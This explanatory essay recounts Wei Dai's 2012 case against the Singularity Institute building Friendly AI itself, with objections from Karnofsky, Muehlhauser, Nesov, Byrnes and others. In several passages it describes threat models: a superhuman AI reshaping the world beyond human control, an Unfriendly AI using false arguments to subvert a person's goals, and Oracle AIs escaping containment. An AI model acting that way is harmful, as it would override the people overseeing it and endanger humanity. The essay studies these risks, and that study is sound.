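# Wei Dai's 2012 case against the Singularity Institute building Friendly AI itself

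## What was the Singularity Institute planning in 2012, and who objected?

In 2011 and 2012 the programmer Wei Dai argued that the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with the risks of superhuman artificial intelligence, should not try to build such an AI itself. The Institute's staff thought that a badly designed AI could wipe out humanity, and they hoped to prevent this by building a well-designed one first. Dai shared their fear but thought their plan would make things worse, because a small team would probably get the design wrong and its research would bring dangerous AI closer. The two sides argued mostly in posts and comments on LessWrong, a discussion site with close ties to the Institute. Dai reopened the question there in December 2025 with *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*.

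Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Institute in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. People in the debate call it SIAI, SI or MIRI. It was tiny when Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others there, who put total spending at around $500,000 a year. The investor Peter Thiel had supplied $250,000 of the previous year's income.

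MIRI (2014) later described its founding premise in terms of doing good efficiently: future people vastly outnumber present ones, so the long-run direction of civilisation matters most, and smarter-than-human AI might be an unusually good way to influence it. Dai, however, recalls that Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) and expected it to have good values by default. Yudkowsky planned only later to design those values deliberately.

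### Why the first superhuman AI would matter so much

Such a deliberately designed system was called Friendly AI, or FAI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term described how a system behaves and did not require it to have anything like human friendliness internally. One of his quick answers to what Friendly behaviour would involve included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". An Unfriendly AI (UFAI) is a superhuman AI whose goals lack this design, whether or not it hates anyone.

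Karnofsky, a critic of the Institute, gave one of the more compact versions of its case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012. It runs roughly as follows. Within 20 to 100 years someone may create an AGI vastly more intelligent than humans. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and it will act to get the highest score. Because it is so much more capable than people, it will be able to reshape the world to that end and nobody will be able to stop it. Everything then depends on whether the utility function fits what humans want. Human values cover a tiny part of the space of possible goals, so a function designed without great care will almost certainly miss them.

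The first such machine was so important because of how quickly it might improve. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that an AI could rewrite itself, add hardware, and run on transistors that switch far faster than neurons fire, so it might pass the human level and keep improving very quickly by human standards. The Institute called this an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent systems design still more sophisticated successors, in fundraising appeals such as the one for the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, which ran until January 2011. If that happened, the first project to succeed would soon have no serious rivals, and a mistake in the AI's goals would be very hard to undo.

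Yudkowsky also said a solution could not rely on the AI staying dim or believing something false, since he expected any such trick to fail in the long run. The cautious assumption was that nobody could restrain the AI by force either, so safety depended almost entirely on its goals. He hoped the design could tolerate programmers' mistakes, and wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the Friendly thing even if every one of its programmers had misunderstood what that was. But that passage describes an ideal, before any engineering trade-offs, and it is unclear how much of it a real team could have achieved.

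If the first machine matters so much, so does the order in which people make discoveries. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Institute called this idea *differential intellectual progress*. The Alignment Forum's entry on the term quotes their definition: "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, they wanted work on safety to outpace work on capability, so that safe superhuman AIs would arrive before arbitrary ones. Dai does not use the phrase in the 2025 post, but it describes his position well. Both sides wanted the safe knowledge to come first, but they disagreed about whether a project to build a Friendly AI would supply it.

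### The plan

In 2011 the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that they were "still trying to lay the basic groundwork for a project to build an FAI". With the right groundwork and the right team, they said, such a project could cost several million dollars a year. Most of the work they listed was preparatory. Researchers were studying decision theory and how a program could keep rewriting its own source code without changing its goal. Others were trying to publish in academic venues. Yudkowsky was writing books on rationality and planned to attend an AGI conference, hoping to make connections that would help form an FAI team later.

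They were also wary of publishing or selling anything generally useful for building AGI. Such knowledge could work directly against their stated mission, which was to make sure that a Friendly AI came before an Unfriendly one.

The next year Muehlhauser, [who had become executive director in 2011], described the team they had in mind.

In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that a "key part of SI's strategy" was to work toward hosting a Friendly AI development team. Its members would need roughly the mathematical ability of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, because the work would require a lot of new mathematics. They would also have to be altruistic, because the fate of humanity might be in their hands, and committed enough not to be lured away by a hedge fund or Google, taking what they knew with them. Muehlhauser guessed that the number of people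 who already met all these requirements might be very close to zero, so the Institute would have to find people with the mathematical ability and train them in the rest.

One item on the list, that recruits be trustworthy, bears directly on Dai's argument. Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, explained that most of the work would concern AI architectures, with a smaller part on "Friendliness theory", and that the architecture work could become more dangerous if it reached people who cared less about safety. Later writers would call this dual-use research, meaning here research that helps to build an Unfriendly AI as much as a Friendly one. Muehlhauser took the danger for granted and proposed to manage it by choosing discreet people.

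Muehlhauser did not think it obvious that a team at the Institute was the right path, and left that question to "much strategic research and debate". He argued that the preparations were worthwhile because a stronger organisation and a supply of gifted, worried mathematicians would be useful whatever the eventual strategy. One commenter objected that the plan seemed to involve a single philosophically minded member surrounded by mathematicians, and asked who would catch that person's mistakes. The commenter thought that if the Institute could not find a second such person, that was reason enough not to build the team.

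Yudkowsky seems to have had fewer doubts about who should build Friendly AI. In 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI "in particular — or at least, a functional equivalent — creating Friendly AI", a line that Dai cites as evidence of the plan. A functional equivalent could be another group with the same ideas and level of care, but that group would still build the AI itself rather than hand a finished theory to whichever laboratory was first able to build one.

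### The dispute over what the plan was

In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this account in a reply to Dai's post. He said he had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and that their plan had nearly always looked different to him: make technical progress on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), build a public field of people working on it, and help key decision-makers think more clearly. He said he understood MIRI's strategy less well during the four or five years when it kept most of its research confidential. He objected most to Dai's original wording, that MIRI planned to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Dai changed this to a "world-altering" Friendly AI.

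The two accounts mostly concern different years. Habryka's decade of conversations starts around 2015. The evidence for a plan to build runs from 2001 to 2013: *Creating Friendly AI*, the GiveWell interview, a video first hosted in 2011 in which Yudkowsky argued that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that the Institute was that someone, then Muehlhauser's two statements. Dai answered that the post was about a debate more than twelve years old, and guessed that different people at MIRI had held different intentions, with Yudkowsky the keenest on taking part in the building and also the most powerful. (MIRI's later interest in a more limited AI, able to carry out a "pivotal act" large enough to end the danger from other projects, muddies people's memories further.)

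Habryka also said that he had picked up the same strategy from the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, most of which predate 2010. So field-building was probably part of the plan early on, and the 2011 interview supports this, but the Institute also hoped to build a Friendly AI itself. The written evidence about 2012 favours Dai on the narrower point that the Institute was working toward a team that would build one, while its director kept open the option of changing course. The phrase "take over the world" is harder to support from these documents, though anyone who expected the first superhuman AI to reshape the world was planning for something on about that scale.

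### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky made the best-known criticism of the time. He imagined that the Institute had built an AGI, had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, and had persuaded 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. He estimated that switching the AGI on would still have an over 90% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as an Unfriendly AI's.

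Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, so it is best read as a strong hunch, though he gave reasons for it. The programmers might formalise their values wrongly, or formalise them correctly and find that the values themselves led to catastrophe. The AI's model of the world might also contain a flaw that showed up only after the AI had made large changes. These worries reflected a general suspicion of complex plans that nobody can test in stages. Karnofsky also quoted a comment by Dai about how often security proofs in cryptography turn out to be wrong, and thought the comment understated the risk.

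Karnofsky's alternative was "tool" AI. In his terms, an agent calculates which action would best serve its goal and then carries it out, while a tool makes the same calculation but only displays the result. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky expected that an AGI could also work this way and would be far safer. It might even help people think through Friendliness well enough to make all the earlier theory moot.

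He told donors that, for now, withholding money from the Institute would probably help its mission more than giving, though he thought it should have some funding. Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered in writing.

### Where Dai stood

Dai was closer to the Institute's research. He had written Crypto++, a free library of cryptographic code, and in 1998 had proposed b-money, an early scheme for digital cash. On LessWrong he proposed updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned which situation it was in. In 2011 the Institute's visiting fellows were trying to formalise and revise the theory, as Murray noted on Karnofsky's interview. Muehlhauser's series on strategy, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, opened with Dai's question, "In what direction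 should we nudge the future" to get the best chance of a good intelligence explosion.

Dai had been proposing alternatives since 2004. In a message that year, which he quotes in the 2025 post, he suggested that the Institute might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and by exploring other approaches to the Singularity, the expected transition to a world with smarter-than-human minds. His example was intelligence amplification (IA), or raising human intelligence through methods such as embryo selection or brain technology. He wanted the Institute to study human cognition and plan for IA so that it would be ready when the technology arrived.

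The first half of the advice was familiar to the Institute. In the Institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) announced a website called "3 Laws Unsafe", timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*. The second half was a bigger departure, since it would have moved effort away from designing an AI at all. Dai did not claim to have invented the idea. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had described IA in 1993 as one of several routes to the Singularity. Dai read Vinge at college and recalls expecting whole academic disciplines to grow up to study which route humanity should take.

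Dai and Karnofsky agreed that a small team's proof of safety deserved little trust, but they favored different alternatives. Karnofsky thought that designing a Friendly utility function was probably beyond even the best team of humans willing to try, and preferred a different kind of machine. In 2011 Dai had proposed holding back AI work until cloning or embryo selection had produced "adult genius-level FAI researchers". That plan makes sense only if somebody should eventually build a Friendly superintelligence, so Dai accepted the Institute's goal but disputed who should pursue it and when.

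## Why did Dai think the attempt would do harm, and what did he want instead?

Dai set out his reasoning in a 2011 post, *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, and later referred readers to it in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Like the Institute, he assumed that humanity will eventually want at least one Friendly superintelligence, because a world with nothing smarter than ordinary humans is unlikely to stay that way for billions of years. People could write such an AI from scratch, or they could first make human minds smarter, through biology or through uploading (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Dai thought the choice depended mainly on how hard it is to write a Friendly AI from scratch, and on how likely the people trying are to produce an Unfriendly one or help someone else do so.

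### The intelligence threshold

The central argument runs roughly like this:

1. Below some level of intelligence, builders have almost no chance of making a Friendly AI.
2. Making a superintelligent Unfriendly AI also takes some minimum of intelligence, and humans seem "at best just barely smart enough" for it.
3. A Friendly AI is at least as hard to build as an Unfriendly one.
4. It would be surprising if the two minimums were the same, so the one for Friendly AI is probably higher, and probably out of our reach.

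Dai concluded that the attempt had a low chance of success even with unlimited money, and a high risk of building or contributing to an Unfriendly AI. He called this his "own feeling" and presented the steps of his argument as an attempt to explain part of an intuition, on a subject where nobody had good formal tools.

Dai's argument depends largely on the claim that humans are "barely" able to build an Unfriendly AI. If they can do it with plenty of ability to spare, a Friendly one could be a good deal harder and still be possible. One commenter thought humans had far more than the minimum ability. People had produced probability theory in the last 500 years, utility theory in the last 100 and a formal theory of causality in the last 50, and the commenter argued that after another five centuries with even one breakthrough per century, "barely" would be the wrong word.

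Dai answered that 500 years was too long to consider. If AGI takes more than a century, then uploading or smarter humans will probably arrive first without any special push, and nobody needs to decide whether to put AI first. So the argument only has to hold for about 100 years. The commenter found that version much more plausible.

Another commenter objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, so the same species could invent windmills and, later, space shuttles. Dai again pointed to the limited time, and also asked whether a slightly less intelligent humanity might have invented windmills but never progressed to shuttles. He argued that a windmill takes mechanical intuition plus trial and error, while a shuttle needs higher mathematics and computers, which people below a certain ability can't understand, let alone invent. The commenter thought the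 less intelligent species would eventually build shuttles if it stumbled on something like science and avoided collapse, though it would take much longer.

I think the commenter is right about intelligence, but the objection weakens Dai's case less than it seems to. The commenter agreed that a Friendly AI would take longer to build than an Unfriendly one, other things being equal, and in a race that is nearly all Dai needs. He can still argue that people of our ability will probably find out how to build an Unfriendly AI first.

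Dai also guessed that the risk of accidentally creating an Unfriendly AI follows an inverted U as the builders' ability increases. He expected the risk to be low for people who can't build a powerful AI, high for people who can build one but can't control it, and low again for people bright enough to get it right or to see that they shouldn't try. A team of Olympiad medallists might be near the peak.

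### How trying could make things worse

Dai thought a failed attempt would do harm beyond wasting some donors' money, and he gave several reasons in the discussion under the 2011 post.

One danger Dai saw was that, without nearly perfect secrecy and security, the team's ideas and code would leak to AGI builders who cared less about Friendliness. Muehlhauser later proposed to manage this danger by recruiting trustworthy people, but Dai doubted that anyone would keep secrets well enough for long. Leaks also do more harm when the work is better, since a team with no useful results has nothing useful to leak.

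Dai also wrote that many people are naturally competitive, and that an effort to build a Friendly AI would give them one more motive to build an AGI of their own. This could happen even if the Institute made no technical progress, as long as people heard about the project and took it seriously.

The attempt could also end in an accident, in which the team finishes a system that it wrongly believes is Friendly. The team would have to get very far for this to happen, so it is hard to count both an accident and a hopeless lack of ability as likely outcomes of the same project. Dai's threshold argument still allows for an accident, because it puts humans just above the level needed to build an Unfriendly AI and below the level needed to build a Friendly one.

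Dai also thought it would be hard for an organisation to campaign for delaying AI while building one itself. If it asked everyone else to stop but carried on, it would look like a competitor seeking a head start.

Finally, Dai thought that work on Friendly AI would draw resources away from intelligence amplification. It is unclear how much, because the Institute had a small budget and wanted mathematicians, whereas embryo selection would mostly have needed biologists.

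### Dual-use topics

Dai asked another commenter whether people interested in Friendly AI should avoid dual-use topics, which would be dangerous to leak. He considered metaethics (what moral claims mean and whether they can be true) and metaphilosophy (what philosophical problems are and how people solve them) safe. Logical uncertainty (how to reason about facts one hasn't worked out but that follow from what one already knows, such as a distant digit of pi) seemed dual-use to him. He thought decision theory was too, to a lesser extent, although he had contributed to it himself.

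By 2012 Dai was less sure that anyone could keep safe topics apart from dangerous ones. In the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, Muehlhauser suggested that some researchers could work in the open on relatively safe problems. His example was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Dai replied that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a problem is safe, and hard to stop research once it has momentum. He had become worried about decision theory, but said he was "having trouble getting even myself to stop".

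The topics also lead into one another. To work out what people would want, a researcher has to understand what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to logical uncertainty. Even if the first researchers were very discreet, their published results would attract others who weren't. Muehlhauser said that he and Yudkowsky agreed with these points, but that open work also had benefits to weigh against its drawbacks.

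### Smarter people first

Dai proposed increasing the number of geniuses, meaning people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, or with an IQ of 180 and above. Cloning and embryo selection were known ways to do this. He later credited Carl Shulman with the term "iterated embryo selection", for repeated rounds of selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. Other possibilities were drugs, brain surgery and uploading, which would involve copying human minds into software and then improving them.

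Cloned geniuses have to grow up before they can do research, so the plan would take at least two decades from the first births. Dai therefore also proposed trying to "delay all significant AI efforts" until the new researchers were ready. He didn't explain in the post how anyone would do this, which is probably the weakest part of the proposal.

Dai thought that making smarter humans was more likely to work in time than building a Friendly AI. One commenter thought it was too slow, because economic and political pressure would produce an Unfriendly AI within a few decades. Dai replied that building a Friendly AI was probably too slow as well. A Friendly AI can't be easier to build than an Unfriendly one, so if AI is hard, Friendly AI is hard too. Making smarter humans could be easy even if AI is hard, because the two difficulties aren't linked in this way. In that case, smarter humans would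 arrive before AI.

He also expected the geniuses to see the danger more clearly and to be less tempted to skip the safety work, since Friendly AI would be less difficult for them relative to Unfriendly AI. If even they couldn't attempt a Friendly AI at acceptable risk, he expected them to notice this and look for a more indirect route. And if amplification ended in disaster anyway, human values would be more likely to keep some influence over the future than if an alien AI had taken over.

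Justin Shovelain had also circulated a draft arguing for amplification first, and told Dai that most of its two dozen or so readers agreed or nearly agreed. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also doubted that anyone could finish a Friendly AI in time, but he wanted to explore several alternatives, including an "Oracle" AI that only answers questions. Dai thought an Oracle would be easy to turn into an Unfriendly AI but hard to turn into a Friendly one, because its owners would still have to solve ethics. He expected that once knowledge of how to build an Oracle spread, someone would fail to contain one or would deliberately make it an agent.

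### Objections to amplification

Yudkowsky had already argued in a 2008 paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that if AI is much harder than intelligence enhancement, enhanced humans will arrive first and working on Friendly AI will have done no harm. If AI is easier, waiting for them could be fatal. He thought deliberately abstaining from Friendly AI work could help only in "a relatively small region of possibility". He was not very confident that Friendly AI was the easier or safer route, and said he might switch jobs if a better route turned up.

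Dai objected to the claim that there would be "no harm done". Yudkowsky's comparison treats the difficulty of AI as a single quantity, but Friendly AI may be harder to build than Unfriendly AI. If Unfriendly AI is about as hard as amplification and Friendly AI is much harder, work on Friendly AI won't finish in time, but it can still take resources from amplification and help Unfriendly AI arrive first. Dai found this case plausible, and if he was right, the region Yudkowsky considered small contains a large share of the probability.

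Muehlhauser responded at more length in *Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI*, a September 2013 post he described as quickly sketched thoughts. He doubted that Friendly AI needed a team with IQs above 200. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably work it out in 50 to 150 years if they were solving the right problems and weren't in a "death race" with the strictly easier problem of Unfriendly AI. But Dai expected such a race, and expected it to be over within a century.

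Muehlhauser's stronger point was that if ordinary clever people failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves much above an IQ of about 140. He knew too many very intelligent people with what he considered terrible ideas about what an AI should maximise. One reader replied that the important comparison was how often a team with IQs of 150 would wrongly believe it had built a Friendly AI, and how often a team with IQs of 200 would.

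Muehlhauser also expected any powerful amplification technology to spread widely and speed up science and the economy. He leaned, "sadly", towards the view that slower growth gives humanity a better chance of Friendly AI. Safety researchers could avoid this by keeping the technology to themselves, but he thought that would be very difficult unless the technology had a serious drawback, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that only the most committed people would accept.

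Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, developed this worry in a 2025 comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He described the comment as about three-quarters his honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. Most of the world's existing geniuses don't work on Friendly AI, and Byrnes thought they had done more to advance Unfriendly AI. So the simplest prediction is that more geniuses would speed up everything, and humanity would end up in the same place sooner.

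Byrnes considered ways the plan might still work. There might be a range of intelligence in which people are smart enough to advance dangerous AI but not smart enough to see that they shouldn't, and amplification would take people past it. This is close to Dai's inverted U. But Byrnes saw little connection between intelligence and good judgment about AI risk in the people around him. He also argued that a few thousand geniuses wouldn't replace the people in charge, since millions of people are already smarter than many leaders and don't hold their jobs. Parents might one day select embryos for personality as well as intelligence, but the science for that didn't exist. On 13 December 2025 he added that even if it did, he saw no reason to expect the increase in truth-seeking children to be out of proportion to the increase in "baby Sam Altmans", a reference to the head of OpenAI.

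This is a serious problem for Dai's plan, which needs the new geniuses to favour safety by a wider margin than existing ones do. Byrnes's evidence comes from the present range of human ability, so it can't rule out a change in judgment far above that range, but Dai offered no evidence that one would occur. Without such a change, the plan depends heavily on the delay, which might be harder to keep up in a world with many more brilliant engineers.

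### Small chances on both routes

Vladimir Nesov, a regular LessWrong commenter, defended early work on Friendly AI while agreeing with much of Dai's pessimism. In 2012 he accepted that the research might raise the risk of an Unfriendly AI within any given number of years, but he thought it also reduced the risk that humanity would never solve Friendly AI. He remembered estimating that risk at roughly 97% if nobody did the research before uploading arrived, and 95% if somebody did.

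Dai asked why Nesov concentrated on building Friendly AI directly when the chance of success was so small. Open research on Friendly AI could lead to an Unfriendly AI sooner, which would reduce the chance of success through mind uploading or intelligence amplification.

Some invented numbers show how this could change the answer. Treat the two routes as separate ways to succeed, so that their chances add up. Suppose early research adds 2 points to the direct route and takes 3 from the amplification route:

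| | Without early research | With early research |
|---|---|---|
| Success by the direct route | 1% | 3% |
| Success by amplification | 10% | 7% |
| Total | 11% | 10% |

The research triples the chance of success on the route it is meant to help, and humanity is still slightly worse off.

Nesov agreed that it would make sense to sacrifice the earlier route if the later one had a much better chance. But he thought the later chance was tiny as well, because the danger from Unfriendly AI would keep growing and a careful project would have to win a race against careless ones. Suppose amplification's chance starts at 2% instead of 10%, and early research cuts it by the same proportion, to 1.4%. The research is then worth doing, because it raises the total from 3% to 4.4%. With these made-up figures, the break-even point is a starting chance for amplification of a little under 7%. Dai and Nesov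 could therefore agree that a Friendly AI team would probably fail and still disagree about whether to have one.

### Computer security, and Dai's doubts about himself

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist whose ideas about digital money were similar to Dai's, thought people worried about superhuman AI should work on computer security and law. He argued that no philosophy invented from scratch could match law, which had developed over more than a thousand years and dealt every day with real people who wanted different things.

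Dai had once held a similar view about security. He started writing Crypto++ shortly after reading Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, partly to help protect people against future entities like the malevolent superintelligence in the book. In July 2012 he explained that he had given up this view because attackers have the advantage in every field of security except cryptography. Even dedicated security software such as OpenSSH and OpenSSL, he noted, had contained flaws that made the systems running it vulnerable.

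His other reason was more philosophical. Suppose an Unfriendly AI uses a convincing but false argument to persuade a person inside an impregnable fortress to give up their goals. Nobody has broken in, but it would be odd to call the person secure. A definition of "secure" that covers this case has to explain what the person's goals are and what counts as subverting them. Dai concluded that fully solving security was not very different from solving Friendliness.

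A month later, in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, Dai questioned his own proposal. He noted that critics of the Institute's plan couldn't agree on what to do instead. Their suggestions included computer security, better laws and institutions, uploading, amplification, Oracle or tool AI, trusting mainstream AGI researchers, and forgetting the Singularity altogether. Ideal reasoners are not supposed to disagree, so he thought most of these critics were probably being less than rational. He knew that he tended to be too optimistic about a technology at first and to lose hope as he learned the details. He was once excited by the ideas of the Cypherpunks, a community that valued privacy and freedom from government intrusion, but gave up on those ideas after inventing some of the key technology and seeing how it would have to work. He thought he might like amplification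 because he knew less about it. He couldn't trust any of the critics, including himself, and he didn't think Yudkowsky and his colleagues were much better.

One commenter replied with a model in which three critics consider 10,000 possible research topics. Each critic has a shortlist of ten, made up of the right topic and nine random ones, and picks a favourite from it at random. The three shortlists together cover about 28 topics, so a wrong topic has only about a 0.3% chance of appearing on any of them. The chance that all three critics pick the right topic as their favourite is one in a thousand. Critics could therefore be very good at rejecting a bad plan and still almost never agree on the best one.

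The model assumes that every critic has the right topic on their list, which is optimistic given that Dai had just called the critics untrustworthy. Dai replied that he hadn't meant the disagreement to vindicate the Institute. He worried that human judgment on the whole question was so noisy as to be "virtually useless". The critics disagreed even about whether a given approach was better or worse than doing nothing, so donors couldn't safely fund the few most popular approaches. Averaging the answers wouldn't help much, because he expected much of the noise to come from systematic biases that wouldn't cancel out.

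## Could the Institute investigate first and decide later?

An obvious reply to Dai's argument was that the Institute should study Friendly AI seriously, then build it or give up depending on what it found. Building one might look like a bad bet in 2012, but that estimate could be wrong, and only more research could show whether it was. Dai set out this defence himself in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (May 2012). He understood it to be the standard view inside the Institute, though perhaps not Yudkowsky's, and wondered why nobody there had used it against him. He later added that Carl Shulman, who did strategy research for the Institute, had given him a version of it.

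The defence only works if the researchers can stop. Shulman thought a small team's ability to stop was one of the main reasons to organise one. He expected such a team to adopt "very high standards of proof", to recognise its own limits and biases, and to abandon any design that it couldn't show to be safe. Dai quoted the passage in 2013. Habryka quoted it again in 2025 and said it was about 14 years old, which would date it to 2011. Shulman was describing a team for which everything else had gone as well as possible, so he wasn't predicting how whichever people the Institute managed to hire would behave.

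Shulman borrowed his phrase for stopping, "halt, melt, and catch fire", from Yudkowsky, who had used it to describe the moment when he admitted that he didn't yet know how to build a safe AI and had to change his plans. That is some evidence that a committed researcher can stop, although by his own account Yudkowsky had avoided that conclusion for the previous six years.

### Why the team might carry on

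Dai thought the defence made sense, except that even the investigation could be dangerous if the people doing it weren't fully rational. They might be overconfident and so overestimate how feasible and safe the project was. They might not want to waste all the theory they had developed, or they might grow attached to their status and identity as Friendly AI researchers. And if the team did decide to give up, some members might disagree and leave to start their own AGI projects, taking the dangerous knowledge with them.

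Whether investigating first helps can depend on how often the team fails to stop when it should. Suppose the study has a 20% chance of finding a safe design, which would raise humanity's chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, and that leaks and competition caused by the study lower that chance by 1 point whatever it finds. If the team always stops when it finds no safe design, the study raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 point on average. If the team wrongly carries on in a quarter of those cases, and each time lowers the chance by 10 points, the study lowers it by 1 point on average. With these invented figures, the study does more harm than good if the team wrongly carries on in more than one in eight of those cases.

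Nobody in the discussion knew how to measure this kind of reliability. One commenter said that the people who understood Friendly AI best might also be the most likely to get attached to working on it. Another thought that a researcher's worst lapses could matter more than their average rationality, so someone who was perfectly rational 99% of the time but had occasional fits of rage might be more dangerous than a steadier, slightly less rational colleague.

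### Safeguards, and what they cost

One commenter suggested giving the feasibility study to people who wouldn't go on to build the AI. Dai had pictured a single team that kept re-examining the danger as it worked. He accepted that a separate team would be less attached to the project, but thought there were probably better ways to spend the extra resources. The commenter replied that donors with concerns like Karnofsky's might be more willing to fund a separate study than a better team of builders, so the two wouldn't necessarily compete for the same money.

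Other commenters wanted people whose whole job was to find faults. One cited a group that wrote software for NASA, where testers and programmers had a partly hostile relationship. Another proposed two teams, one trying to prove that a design was feasible and the other trying to disprove it, perhaps swapping roles partway through.

Independent teams can also help estimate how many mistakes remain, a method publishers use with proofreaders. If one proofreader finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the book probably contains about 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). They have found 25 between them, so about five are left. But this assumes that the proofreaders miss errors independently. A commenter quoted a 1997 paper by Hatton on software, describing an experiment in which separate programmers tended to make the same kinds of mistake. Hatton still concluded that several versions were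 better than one good one. Researchers who shared a philosophy would probably share many of its errors too.

The most demanding proposal, which seems to be Dai's own, was based on how cryptographers choose a standard algorithm. Dozens of teams submit designs and attack one another's, and the rest of the field joins in. According to the comment, this is a good model for Friendly AI, but the organisation building one probably wouldn't have the money and people for it.

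All these ideas had the same problem. In 2013 Dai wrote that every reasonable safeguard suggested so far would at least double the resources needed and make the careful team even slower relative to people who didn't care about Friendliness. A commenter had made a similar point in 2012, that if funding grows slowly, a team with few safeguards can afford to start sooner and will also work faster.

Another commenter was more hopeful, arguing that if AGI was decades away and the cautious view was correct, everyone competent would come to accept that view, and only unfunded cranks would skip the safeguards. The first commenter replied with a scenario in which researchers finish the theory of Friendly AI in 2050 and everyone accepts it by 2070. By 2090 several governments can afford an ordinary AGI, but none can afford a Friendly one until 2120. The commenter asked whether all of them would wait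 30 years when the first to act might control the whole future. The optimist thought they would, because they'd know that building an ordinary AGI meant death. But to know that, they would need proof that all the other designs were disastrous, which a proof that one design is Friendly doesn't provide.

### Open research without an endgame

Nesov thought the Institute could put off some of these dangers by doing its research openly at first and in secret later. In 2012 he accepted that nobody should carry out the last stage of the project in public, but he thought early open research would develop the theory faster. It would also help researchers judge when they understood enough to continue in secret, and give them something to show the brilliant young mathematicians they needed to recruit. Since the theory hardly existed yet, he thought it was too early to close the research.

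Dai replied that this assumed there would be an "endgame", meaning an actual attempt to build a Friendly AI with unenhanced humans. If there was a large chance that the Institute would decide against the attempt, it was no longer clear that open research should continue, because the early work might produce only side effects.

This is a serious problem for the defence Dai had credited to Shulman. The more willing the Institute is to give up, the less likely it is to benefit from the open work, but the published results stay public either way. The Institute already supported research associates who could publish openly, and Dai asked why nobody had raised these dangers when they discussed publishing papers on his own decision theory. One commenter, who admitted to a strong emotional reaction, said the Institute should halt all research until it had settled the matter with Dai or others who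 had reservations.

### When a proof isn't enough

Under Shulman's rule, a team abandons designs that it can't show to be safe. Dai also worried about designs that the team believed it had shown to be safe. In the comment that Karnofsky quoted in May 2012, Dai wrote that a safety proof might contain an error, or might be valid but use the wrong definition of safety. He said both problems happened often in cryptography, even after decades of work on the methods. Dai had himself published an attack on SSH2, a protocol for secure connections between computers.

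Someone asked why Dai compared Friendliness with security, since proofs that an algorithm is correct seem to fail less often than security proofs. Dai guessed that algorithms are easier to test, which weeds out false claims before anyone tries to prove them, and that correctness is easier to define for an algorithm than security is for a system. He thought Friendliness was even harder to test and define than security.

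MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gave examples of both kinds of failure. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that decrypting messages in his system without the key was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Rabin's proof was sound, but it didn't cover that attack. In the other example, cryptographers published a new signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page proof of security. The proof contained an error that nobody noticed, and in 2009 others showed that the scheme was easy to break.

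MIRI accepted that the same could happen with Friendliness, and thought Friendliness looked much harder to specify than security, because it involved a lot of philosophy and people are bad at philosophy. But it argued that an AI might work with a proof and definitely wouldn't without one. It also quoted Yudkowsky's 2005 argument that a very long proof is as reliable as a short one if the system of logic is consistent, whereas each step in most long arguments adds another chance of failure. Proofs therefore help with errors in reasoning, but they don't help if the team has proved the wrong thing, and MIRI and Dai seem to have agreed about that danger.

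### Turning vague ideas into mathematics

To prove the right thing, somebody has to turn a vague idea like "what the designers would want" into exact mathematics. In November 2012 a sceptic called it preposterous to think that anyone could prove a superhuman AI safe before switching it on. A commenter whom Dai later referred to as Steve replied that people had already done something similar with several vague ideas:

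- Claude Shannon gave surprise an exact measure. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and a one-in-1,024 event carries ten.
- Bayesian decision theory did this for rational choice. An agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total.
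- Solomonoff induction did it for Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. It treats each explanation as a computer program and halves the program's starting weight for every extra bit of length.

Steve admitted that each theory depended on simplifying assumptions. Solomonoff induction, for example, needs a way to tell whether any given program will ever finish, which no ordinary computer can do in general. But researchers can still use the ideal version to design and judge practical ones. Steve hoped for a similar core theory of how an AI should work out its designers' wishes, simple enough for people to check even if the AI's later behaviour was complicated.

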